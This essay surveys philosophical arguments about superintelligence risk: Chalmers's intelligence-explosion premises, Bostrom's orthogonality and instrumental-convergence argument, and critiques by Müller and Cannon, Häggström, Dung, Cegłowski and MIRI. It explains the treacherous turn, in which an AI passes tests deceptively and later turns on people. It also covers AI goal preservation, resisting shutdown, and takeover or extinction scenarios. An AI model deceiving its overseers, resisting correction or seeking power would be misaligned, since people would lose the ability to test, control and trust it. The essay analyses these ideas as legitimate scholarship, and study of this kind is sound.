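AI++ is a demanding standard, since such a system would be as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. The timing is much less demanding, since "before long" means roughly within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades.

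Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It can be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as a decision by people or machines not to build a successor. A successful worldwide ban on advanced AI would therefore be consistent with Chalmers's conclusion.

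Chalmers defended each premise separately. For equivalence, he argued that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce its intelligence, and that an artificial version of evolution could repeat what natural evolution did. For extension, he argued that at least some methods of building human-level AI will be open to further improvement. For amplification, he relied on the **proportionality thesis**, which holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

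Suppose we could measure intelligence in points, and the first AI+ is 10 points above the human level. If every system can design a successor at least 10 points better than itself, the tenth system will be at least 100 points above the human level, and later systems will eventually pass any level we choose. But if each gain is half the previous one, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. The systems then keep improving forever but never get more than 20 points above the human level, so there is no intelligence explosion.

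A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a good test of this thesis. If we could train a teacher better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, that teacher could train still better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may shrink the gains. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different from training teachers.

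Chalmers's argument requires only enough generations of AI to reach AI++, which is a finite number. It doesn't require infinite growth, although the word "singularity" may suggest it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the mathematical conditions for growth that becomes infinite at a particular date. The gains must add up to infinity, while the times needed to achieve them must add up to a finite total. For example, if the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. If every generation took two years, there would be no such date, however large the gains.

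Chalmers also avoided defining intelligence. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, noted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that Chalmers relies instead on the idea that many cognitive abilities go together with intelligence, so if they explode, intelligence might too. This makes the argument harder to refute by disputing a definition, but it leaves open which abilities an AI++ would have.

Most importantly, harm does not appear in the premises or the conclusion. Chalmers did think the values of AI systems would be crucial, and he discussed how people might manage the arrival of superintelligence. But someone who expects AI++ to be wonderful can accept the whole argument, and a proof that AI++ would be friendly would not contradict any part of it.

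### What the symposium attacked

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's 2010 article. Chalmers counted about four as endorsing the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. He thought only three of those seven had addressed his premises in detail.

Most of the sceptics' objections concern the equivalence premise. Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain and its evolution might be too complex to reproduce, and Igor Aleksander argued that human-level AI is far off. Susan Greenfield and Francis Heylighen thought that AI might lack things essential to human intelligence, such as understanding and a body. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for developing human-level AI, and that engineers could give an AI system a body and put it in a rich environment.

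In one of the responses, Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised a subtler problem for the argument from evolution. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if this happens on almost no others, so our existence may be weak evidence about how easily artificial evolution could do the same. Chalmers granted that this problem and the worry about complexity had weakened the argument from evolution. That left the equivalence premise with less support, and he said it should rest mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

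Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class than their own, so one of the premises must be false. Chalmers answered that a mouse and Einstein may well belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within it.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, disputed amplification. He argued that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, as when each gain is half the last. He also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers thought McDermott had misread him on both points. In the original article, Chalmers had specified that each step must be at least some fixed size, and had used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough.

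Judging by his own account, Chalmers was right about what his text said, but McDermott's worry remains. Specifying a minimum step makes the reasoning valid without showing that real systems could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers accepted that this was open to question and suggested that smarter systems would find new methods when the old ones ran out. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and expressed "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on it.

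Chalmers thought other critics had missed his conclusion or his subject. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce AI++ levels of intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing, since gains of three IQ points per decade would add up to only 90 points in 300 years. Daniel Dennett read the article as really about consciousness. Chalmers called that a misreading and said he had not made a remark that Dennett attributed to him. Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity might destroy itself first. Chalmers had no objection, because he had already listed catastrophe as a defeater.

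These are one author's judgments of his own critics, so they deserve some caution, but they do show that writing out numbered premises isn't enough to make critics address them.

### Bostrom's argument step by step

Bostrom started roughly where Chalmers stopped. His 2012 paper defended orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* combined them with a claim about the first superintelligence:

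1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton, which would let it shape the future of life from Earth.
2. It could have almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that it will share human values.
3. For a very wide range of final goals, it would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit.
4. Human bodies contain usable resources, and people need many other resources to stay alive.
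5. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone, and the outcome "could easily" be rapid human extinction.

The third step is stronger than the claim that most agents want some resources. Bostrom argued that even a machine that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue if it had nothing better to do and lost nothing it cared about by using the resources.

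He thought that expansion could come to require very few resources. A singleton with advanced technology could launch a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials on other planets, and one successful launch could start the colonization of much of the universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the extra resources to defend it. Expansion might require too many resources for a machine without this technology, and if a machine started late, rivals might already have taken everything within reach.

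Bostrom also noted that humans might be a threat to the machine and are certainly physical resources. A machine calculating the digits of pi could cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, but it would kill everyone if its situation changed so that doing so would produce more.

The word "easily" makes the conclusion stronger than a claim of mere possibility. Orthogonality alone can't support that stronger claim, but Bostrom partly supports it by arguing separately that simple goals are probably easier to build in than human values. A critic could accept all three main claims and still reject "easily" by arguing that developers are likely to get the goal right. Later authors restated Bostrom's argument in several ways, and some changed its claim about probability.

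### Why Bostrom needs the treacherous turn

An obvious reply is that nobody would release such a machine without testing it. Developers could keep it on an isolated computer and release it only if it behaves well for a long time. This reply offers a way to avoid the outcome Bostrom describes without contradicting any of his premises.

Bostrom answered with the **treacherous turn**, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and starts to act against people once it is strong enough that they can't stop it. He based this on instrumental convergence. A machine with friendly goals will behave well during a test, but so will one with unfriendly goals if it understands its situation, because good behaviour gets it released. Yudkowsky and colleagues had described this pretence in 2010, and Bostrom developed it into a reply to a particular objection.

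Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their system has dangerous goals. If a safe system always passes their tests but a dangerous one passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If dangerous systems also always pass, a pass leaves the chance at 20%, and a longer test of the same kind makes no difference.

The system might cooperate for years without planning a betrayal and then discover a better way to achieve its goal, as in the example of the machine that calculates pi. Testing its plans during those years would not reveal a plan it had not yet formed.

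If this answer applied to every AI system, good behaviour could never count as evidence of safety, even in very simple systems. The argument is more convincing for systems that can recognize a test and plan beyond it. Even for those, tests of something other than behaviour might help. Bostrom needs to claim only that passing behavioural tests is weak evidence that a superintelligence is safe.

### From amplification to the singleton

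None of the five steps is about how fast AI will improve. Bostrom discusses speed earlier in his book, as a reason to believe that one project could get far enough ahead to form a singleton. Yudkowsky and colleagues also worried about speed because AI might reach superintelligence before researchers and governments could develop adequate safety measures. That would make the treacherous turn harder to survive, whether one project led or several advanced quickly together.

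Suppose a critic shows that Chalmers's amplification premise is false. Bostrom's five steps don't include that premise, because they start from the assumption that someone has built a superintelligence. Depending on why amplification fails, though, the criticism could still weaken that assumption or Bostrom's claim about a singleton.

Intelligence may have a ceiling. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) reports the views of the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Like McDermott, he argued that a system might keep improving itself forever without its total improvement ever passing a fixed limit. He also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. The philosopher David Thorstad later developed the case for diminishing returns in much more detail.

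A ceiling barely above the human level would seriously undermine Bostrom's starting assumption. But his superintelligence only has to greatly exceed human performance in almost every field, and that gap could be much smaller than the one between people and mice. Chalmers made a similar point in reply to McDermott: even if algorithms could improve no further, faster hardware might let a machine do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage without being AI++. A ceiling would still make a singleton less likely, because rivals could catch up once the leader reached it.

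Amplification could also fail because each improvement takes too long. A superintelligence might then arrive much later, perhaps with human researchers still doing much of the work. This would weaken the singleton step, since competitors would have time to copy the leader's discoveries. A world government that formed gradually would also be a singleton, but it wouldn't support this argument because it would not have the first superintelligence's goals.

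Without a singleton, the claims about orthogonality and human dependence on resources would be unaffected. Instrumental convergence could still be true, but Bostrom's reasons for expecting unlimited expansion would be weaker for a machine with serious rivals. The argument would need a new explanation of how several superintelligences, or one without complete control, might cause extinction.

Progress could be too slow to produce Bostrom's singleton but fast enough for Chalmers's argument. Suppose getting from AI+ to AI++ takes ten generations, and a rival project is one year behind the leader. If each generation takes four years, the leader reaches AI++ after 40 years, and the rival is never more than one generation behind. If each generation takes a month, the leader reaches AI++ before the rival has built AI+. Chalmers's amplification premise is true in both cases, but a critic who shows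 that generations will take years removes Bostrom's main reason to expect a singleton.

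## 2014 to 2021: readers restate Bostrom, and one version is called invalid

Bostrom developed his argument over several chapters of *Superintelligence*, so readers who wanted to test it had to restate it first. At least four did so between 2014 and 2021, each with a different set of premises. Müller and Cannon called their own restatement invalid. Whether this is also a problem for Bostrom's argument depends on what they changed.

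### Four lists of premises

The philosopher John Danaher stayed closest to the book. In 2014 blog posts, he took three claims from it: a "first mover thesis" (the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton), orthogonality, and instrumental convergence. He added Bostrom's point that human bodies contain useful atoms and that people depend on many other resources. He concluded that the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

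That conclusion is slightly weaker than Bostrom's, which says that extinction "could easily" follow. Danaher kept "easily" in an intermediate step, about how the machine might come to have goals unlike ours, but dropped it from the conclusion. He then treated the conclusion as equivalent to a significant existential risk, which "could" alone doesn't establish. Elsewhere he was careful to tell readers that he had reworded Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn.

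Betz made larger changes. He replaced the first mover thesis with a premise called "Superpower", which holds that a seed superintelligence (an early one that can go on to improve itself) has the mental and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The premise doesn't mention singletons or being first, but the power it describes is still close to a decisive strategic advantage, since a system that can take everything can dominate the world. However, Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence *may* get that far, whereas Betz's premise is that a seed superintelligence *has* the means. A critic who showed that only a few such systems could ever dominate the world would refute Betz's premise but not Bostrom's.

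Betz also stated instrumental convergence more strongly than Bostrom did. Bostrom claimed that a very wide range of final goals would give a machine reasons to gather resources. In Betz's version, all superintelligent systems are likely to want as many physical resources as possible, "no matter what their final goals". A machine whose only goal is to do nothing is a counterexample to Betz's premise but not to Bostrom's claim, which allows exceptions.

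Self-improvement is less important in Betz's version, where it is one of two independent reasons for thinking that someone might create a superintelligence this century. The other is that engineers could take several technical routes. Oddly, though, Betz's conclusion is about what would follow an intelligence explosion. If no explosion happened, the conclusion might be true without applying to our future.

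In December 2018, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* opened a five-part series addressed to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It criticized Bostrom for being vague about which argument he was making, and then listed seven premises. The first four are that superintelligence will probably arrive within decades or centuries, that some superintelligent agent will then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, that it will probably capture most of the resources in the reachable universe, and that it will probably use them in ways that conflict with human values. The other three lead to the conclusion that the movement should devote a large share of its money and talent to AI safety.

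Bostrom's book doesn't draw that conclusion, and the series' author acknowledged that two of the seven premises come from the movement, not the book. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are missing from the list, although they reappear as reasons for the premises about resources and values. Extinction is missing too, so a machine that took every other galaxy and left people alone on Earth would satisfy the "AI Doom Scenario" in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*. Each premise is only a claim that something is likely, so together they don't make the scenario likely. As before, four premises with an 80% chance each have about a 41% chance of all being true.

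Some objections to the premise about the universe have little to do with extinction. A later part of the series argued that alien civilizations might already have claimed much of space, and that a machine might care only about the solar system. It granted that an AI out of control could still do great harm to life on Earth. These objections don't defeat Danaher's conclusion, because killing everyone requires only nearby resources.

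Müller and Cannon produced the shortest list, which combined orthogonality with what they called the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The table compares the four versions.

| | Danaher (2014) | Betz (2017) | *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) | Müller and Cannon (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage and form a singleton | A seed superintelligence has the means to control all resources on Earth | Some superintelligence will probably gain a decisive advantage | Superintelligent AI would be out of human control |
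| **Final goals** | Almost any goal is possible | Abilities do not determine goals | Probably in conflict with human values | Any goal is possible |
| **Resources** | A wide range of goals favour unlimited acquisition | All superintelligent systems are likely to want as much as possible | The machine will probably capture most of the reachable universe | No premise |
| **Conclusion** | It could cause human extinction | Catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion | A bad use of the universe is likely, so AI safety deserves much more money and talent | Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk |

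Müller and Cannon's version uses "out of human control" to explain why nobody would stop the machine, where Bostrom's uses the singleton. But being out of human control requires much less than being a singleton. A computer worm that copies itself faster than people can delete it is out of control, though it might do little more than slow down some office computers.

In another respect, Müller and Cannon claimed more than Bostrom did. He wrote that the first superintelligence may form a singleton, and they wrote that superintelligent AI *would* be out of control. Their reason was that it is hard to control something more intelligent than we are, which supports "may" better than "would". Müller acknowledged in the online discussion that the argument might not need "would". With "could" instead, the premises establish only that a catastrophe is possible.

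### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon thought that both premises are true if read correctly, but that the correct readings involve different kinds of intelligence. For the singularity claim, they used Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and called this general intelligence. For orthogonality, they used his narrower meaning, skill at finding the means to a given end, and called this instrumental intelligence.

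With the two meanings of "intelligence" marked, the first premise is that an AI system with superhuman *general* intelligence would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal. Nothing follows from these premises alone about which goals a system with superhuman general intelligence could have.

Müller and Cannon considered the natural reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, and answered that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part. By analogy, any typing speed can go with any opinion about evolution, and a great biologist may type very fast. It doesn't follow that a great biologist could hold any opinion about evolution, because the other qualities that make someone a great biologist limit which opinions they could hold.

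Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the word means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that a machine better than people at nearly every mental task could still have any goal. They found this hard to believe, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see it as a waste of a life. A defender would have to claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them afterwards, or would revise them without acting differently. Müller and Cannon thought human experience counted against all four claims.

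If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis still holds, but it becomes unclear why the machine would be dangerous. Müller and Cannon pointed out that AlphaGo was already superhuman at the board game Go and threatened nobody. Such a program optimizes its play without modeling the rest of the world. To become a threat, it would have to reason about things outside the game, as Omohundro's chess computer does when it infers that it needs electricity.

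Müller and Cannon called this "widening the frame" and illustrated it with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argued that a machine able to do what the general does has something very like general intelligence, which again raises the question of why it wouldn't also examine its final goal.

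This is where instrumental convergence enters their paper. They quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and replied that a robot able to realize this has already widened the frame. They therefore discussed convergence without making it a premise. It is easy to lose sight of that difference. A footnote in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites them as a critical discussion of both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. That is accurate about the paper, but a reader might conclude that they had restated an argument with both premises and shown it to be invalid. (Later work, such as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), examines convergence directly.)

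Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary program called "AlphaGo+++", which has superhuman instrumental intelligence and the goal of winning at Go. They listed fourteen thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI expect it to have four of them: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon argued that the same people assume it can't have the other ten, which include the thoughts that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that some things are more important than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. They wrote that the line between the two groups "seems to be arbitrary".

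Müller and Cannon also considered adding a premise. One candidate was that any goal is as good as any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting. Another was that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. They thought this second premise would need a substantial defence and would make orthogonality unnecessary. Their critics later defended a very similar idea, but as an explanation of orthogonality rather than a replacement for it.

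### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Häggström accepted the two-premise argument as a fair account of an important part of how researchers think about AI risk. He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises and saw no need for a second kind, because he couldn't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

He considered the four ways of resisting the charge. He agreed that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can do. He also agreed that it would act on any goal it adopted, because an AI system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thought it was an open question how often it would reflect. His case therefore rests on the claim that it would rarely revise its final goal when it reflected.

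Suppose a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't changed its mind yet, it can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström pointed out that this is itself a case of instrumental convergence, because keeping one's present goal helps achieve almost any goal. He was therefore defending the two-premise argument with a claim that the argument leaves out.

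Häggström imagined an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine rewrites its own goal because doing so will produce the most paperclips.

Häggström's answer to the Go example distinguishes two senses of "accessible". A thought is accessible to a machine in the weaker sense if the machine can consider it, and in the stronger sense if the machine can come to believe it. Häggström held that all the thoughts on the list are accessible in the weaker sense, but that greater intelligence can make a false thought *less* accessible in the stronger sense. It is harder, for example, for an intelligent person to believe that the moon consists of green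 cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing everyone has negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine would reject that thought because it reasons well.

A reader in the online discussion reached a similar answer by putting a decent person in the program's position. In the reader's example, you learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. Your loved ones will go free if white wins a certain game of Go, and will be tortured forever if black wins. You would happily bribe the character playing black, make sure nobody switched you off, and remove anyone who might interfere. You would care about honour and promises only as far as they affected the game. The line between the two lists no longer looks arbitrary, because it follows what you care about.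 But you would still have ordinary human values underneath, and Müller and Cannon could say that an intelligent machine would discover those values.

Häggström saw that his own answer depended on there being no standard of value apart from the machine's goal. For a superintelligence to become good simply by thinking, he argued, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubted that it held, but admitted that most of his reasoning would fail if it did. He also admitted "a bit of circularity" in assuming that a machine can have a fixed final goal, since that is part of what he was trying to defend.

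He concluded that this uncertainty lowers the risk but does not remove it. Suppose someone gives the Tall Order a 25% chance of being true, and the risk from AI would be zero if it were true and 12% if it were false. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 12%, or 9%.

Putting the risk at zero may be too optimistic, because objective morality might not favour keeping people alive. Bostrom's book considers the possibility that only pleasure has value. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon had written that those who warn of existential risk don't hold that human extinction might be both morally best and regrettable. Häggström replied that they had overlooked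 this passage, which comes very close to that view. He also called their account of relativism "a pretty bad straw man". They had suggested that people who reject objective morality can't discuss which ethical view is better, but Häggström rejects it and has such discussions almost daily.

Dung argued in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the charge rests on a misunderstanding of orthogonality. Orthogonality is a claim about intelligence and final goals, and it allows for a superintelligence that understands morality perfectly. Such a machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following them. It could reconsider its goals but would usually have no motive to change them.

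Dung was also less worried than Häggström about objective morality. Many philosophers are moral internalists, who hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Internalists accept that some people talk fluently about ethics without caring about it, but say that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements. Dung observed that an internalist could say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, and that this wouldn't make the machine any safer. This doesn't quite refute Häggström's conditional, because Häggström's Tall Order includes the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn moral truths. But it does suggest that the assumption is a large one, since an agent could be very intelligent without making genuine moral judgements.

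The Tall Order also requires an unusual combination of views: moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) and internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

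The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people seem to change their final goals, for example when they convert to a religion. Dung suggested that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't change. He also suggested that AI systems may differ from people. Developers train many of them to maximize a reward, and they can train a system to pursue almost any reward very skilfully, even one for moving in circles forever. But much of this evidence comes from video games, and Müller and Cannon already agree that orthogonality holds for narrow skills. Dung acknowledged that nobody knows whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

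Readers in the online discussion raised the variety of human goals as a difficulty for Müller and Cannon. Hitler, the mathematician Andrew Wiles and a Buddhist seeking nirvana were all generally intelligent, and each pursued a very different goal for years. Müller and Cannon answered a related comment by saying that they assumed the results of reflection are "not random". Another reader noted that change can be systematic without being benign. Reflection might, for example, lead machines to resent the people who built them. Müller and Cannon granted that they had no theory of goals and that they might be making an assumption about the nature of morality that they hadn't discussed.

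### An argument map treats them as one

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* diagrams each step from premises to conclusion as its own node, and an objection to validity attacks that node. The paper gives Bostrom's step and Müller and Cannon's step the same identifier, so the software merges them. Müller and Cannon's charge that their own restatement is invalid therefore automatically counts against Bostrom too. Once the two arguments are judged "essentially the same", the objection is applied to Bostrom without anyone examining whether it holds for his version.

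We can test the judgement by looking for a discovery that would damage only one of the two arguments. The arrival of several evenly matched superintelligences would be one, since it would rule out Bostrom's singleton but neither of Müller and Cannon's premises. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* considers removing this difficulty by treating "the technological singularity" and "a singleton" as equivalent, but a world government can be a singleton without any AI.

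Only Bostrom's argument has instrumental convergence as a premise, so refuting that premise would count against his argument alone. The commentary suggests that if orthogonality holds for both kinds of intelligence, instrumental convergence is "irrelevant to the existential threat argument". Showing that orthogonality holds for both might answer the charge of equivocation, but the argument would still lack the step that instrumental convergence supplies.

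So the arguments are different, although both use orthogonality. A more accurate diagram would give each argument its own step and connect both steps to a single orthogonality premise. An objection to orthogonality would then apply to both arguments, while an objection to one step would count against the other only if it could be shown to apply there too.

### Whether the charge reaches Bostrom

Bostrom's argument leaves room for equivocation because it requires a machine with enough ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and requires that the same machine could have almost any final goal. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* attacked this combination almost three years before Müller and Cannon's paper. It identifies three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at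 prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all of Bostrom's claims plausible. It says he needs the broad ability when he credits a superintelligence with "superpowers" such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research, and the single quantity when he argues that intelligence could grow at an accelerating rate. He needs planning skill when he defends orthogonality, because an agent that could do everything people do would also be able to criticize its own goals. A commenter replied that a machine might improve several abilities at once, so rapid growth doesn't require a single quantity, and that some brilliant people have had terrible desires.

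Müller and Cannon asked why the machine's realizations would stop before it saw the point of reflecting on its goals. Restoring instrumental convergence adds another realization, which on their account is further evidence of a mind broad enough to question its goals. But it also suggests an answer, because one of Bostrom's convergent subgoals is keeping one's present final goals. If Bostrom is right, the machine could reflect on its goal for any length of time and would usually decide to keep it.

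Some versions that include convergence don't support this answer. Betz's premise mentions only acquiring resources, so it gives no reason why a machine would keep its goal. A defender of that reconstruction would have to add one, while Bostrom's defenders can take one from his text.

Bostrom also seems able to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, namely skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends across nearly all the domains people care about. This is broad enough to cover hacking and persuasion. It also includes a thorough understanding of ethics, because a machine has to know what people think is right in order to persuade them. It doesn't include a tendency to agree with them, just as a con artist can understand honesty well enough to imitate it without being honest.

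If Bostrom's argument can use this one meaning, the charge of invalidity doesn't apply to it. The other half of Müller and Cannon's dilemma, that orthogonality is false of any intelligence broad enough to be dangerous, still applies. But that is an objection to a premise, and it is much harder to establish, because Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence *could* have almost any final goal. To refute this, critics would have to show that nearly all such machines, and not just some, would become kinder on reflection, whatever goals they started with.

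The objection is stronger against the word "easily". If there is a 30% chance that the first superintelligence starts out with a dangerous goal, and reflection would correct that goal in time in two thirds of cases, the chance of disaster from this source falls to 10%. But the correction has to come before the disaster. One reader joked that a machine might destroy all life, fill the galaxies with supercomputers to prove theorems about Go, and decide 30 million years later that Go didn't matter.

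Dung notes that an AI system might overpower humanity without superhuman ability in every domain, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. The fewer abilities this requires, the less reason there is to expect the system to reason well about morality too. Müller and Cannon accept part of this, since they end by warning that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny that such AI would be superintelligent. Bostrom's defenders could concede that point about the term and ask how much damage such a system could do.

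## 2016 to 2025: objections from public debate and the premises they touch

In April 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She said she expected a superintelligent system to care about human values, and that the subject draws attention away from more important problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* as an example of criticism that appears mostly in the media and rarely in academic journals.

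Mitchell's remark about values denies a premise of Bostrom's argument, that a superintelligence might not share human values. Her remark about attention doesn't deny any premise, and could be correct even if AI were likely to kill everyone. Other critics attack the inference, as Müller and Cannon did when they argued that it equivocates. Public critics often make several of these objections together, so each has to be checked separately.

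### Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended the talk in 2026.

Cegłowski listed six premises for "Bostrom's argument": thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; minds far smarter than ours are possible; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an AI would work at the speed of a computer; and an AI would want to improve itself, whatever its goals. He said that disaster follows if all six are accepted, but they lead at most to an intelligence explosion, much as in Chalmers's argument. He introduced dangerous goals only afterwards, when he explained that the machines in these stories are "evil by default". He did not include a decisive lead over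 rivals among the premises.

He illustrated the argument with a robot comedian that spends a weekend rewriting itself and becomes so funny that everyone who talks to it dies laughing. He called this a caricature and said he wanted to vaccinate his listeners against the argument.

MIRI answered Cegłowski point by point, and praised him for laying out Bostrom's full argument with only minor errors. That praise was generous, given what the list leaves out, and one of the errors matters more than MIRI suggested. Bostrom says that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want it. Cegłowski objected that his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, did nothing but smoke and play World of Warcraft. The roommate is a counterexample only to the claim about every machine.

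Some of Cegłowski's other objections to the substance of the argument deny that intelligence brings power. His examples are that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out emus in the 1930s. If superior intelligence gave so little power, that would weaken every version of the argument in which machines overpower people. MIRI replied that people are much easier to persuade or hire than cats, and that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, employ freelancers and copy itself. It added that people once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu example shows that the more intelligent side can lose a campaign, which is compatible with Bostrom's claim that the first superintelligence *may* gain a decisive advantage.

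Other objections concern speed. Nobody can operate on the part of their own brain that does neurosurgery, and children need years of contact with other people before they can do much. These objections count against an intelligence explosion, and affect Bostrom's argument mainly by weakening his reasons to expect a singleton. MIRI answered that a program can modify its own code and that machines can pool experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in 20 years. By MIRI's estimate, Britain's National Health Service handles that many visits in 3.6 hours, so a year of its records would contain about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. But Cegłowski argued that an AI would have to learn by dealing with people at human speed, and reading records of other doctors' consultations may not be a substitute.

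Cegłowski said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming ethics correctly on the first attempt. This is an objection to a proposed remedy, and if he is right, Bostrom has more reason to worry. MIRI agreed with the objection and recommended that developers give advanced systems limited tasks instead.

MIRI's paraphrases are mostly fair, but at least two of them change the objection. Under the heading "wooly definitions", Cegłowski complained that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can be maximized. He suggested that human intelligence might be a compromise, and that anything much smarter might be crippled by despair. MIRI restated this as a charge that the argument uses one word in two senses, and replied that it knew of no case where Bostrom did so. This restatement turns an objection to a premise into an objection to an inference.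 MIRI also argued that abilities such as working memory help with almost every mental task, which is relevant to the original complaint but doesn't rule out that human intelligence is a compromise.

Cegłowski also objected that believers multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities and conclude that no other problem deserves attention, while California has the highest poverty rate in the United States. MIRI summarized this objection as "truly massive amounts of value are at stake" and answered that pivotal moments in history have happened before. This answer would satisfy someone who doubted that we live at such a moment, but not someone worried about tiny probabilities or neglected poor people. Elsewhere in the reply, MIRI correctly identified Cegłowski's main concern as distraction from present misuse of AI.

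Half of the 22 objections MIRI counted are about the people who believe in AI risk. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who argue brilliantly that a UFO is coming. He argued that we would have good reason to suspect a cult even if we couldn't refute them. Such an objection gives us a reason to distrust our judgement of all the premises, without denying any particular one. MIRI accepted appearances as evidence, but only until we have examined the arguments, because the same suspicion would have led people to bet against the Wright brothers.

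MIRI ended by listing five beliefs, and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that an AI system could double its abilities through self-improvement in closer to weeks than years. Bostrom's five steps don't include that claim, so refuting it might sway MIRI more than it should sway a reader of Bostrom.

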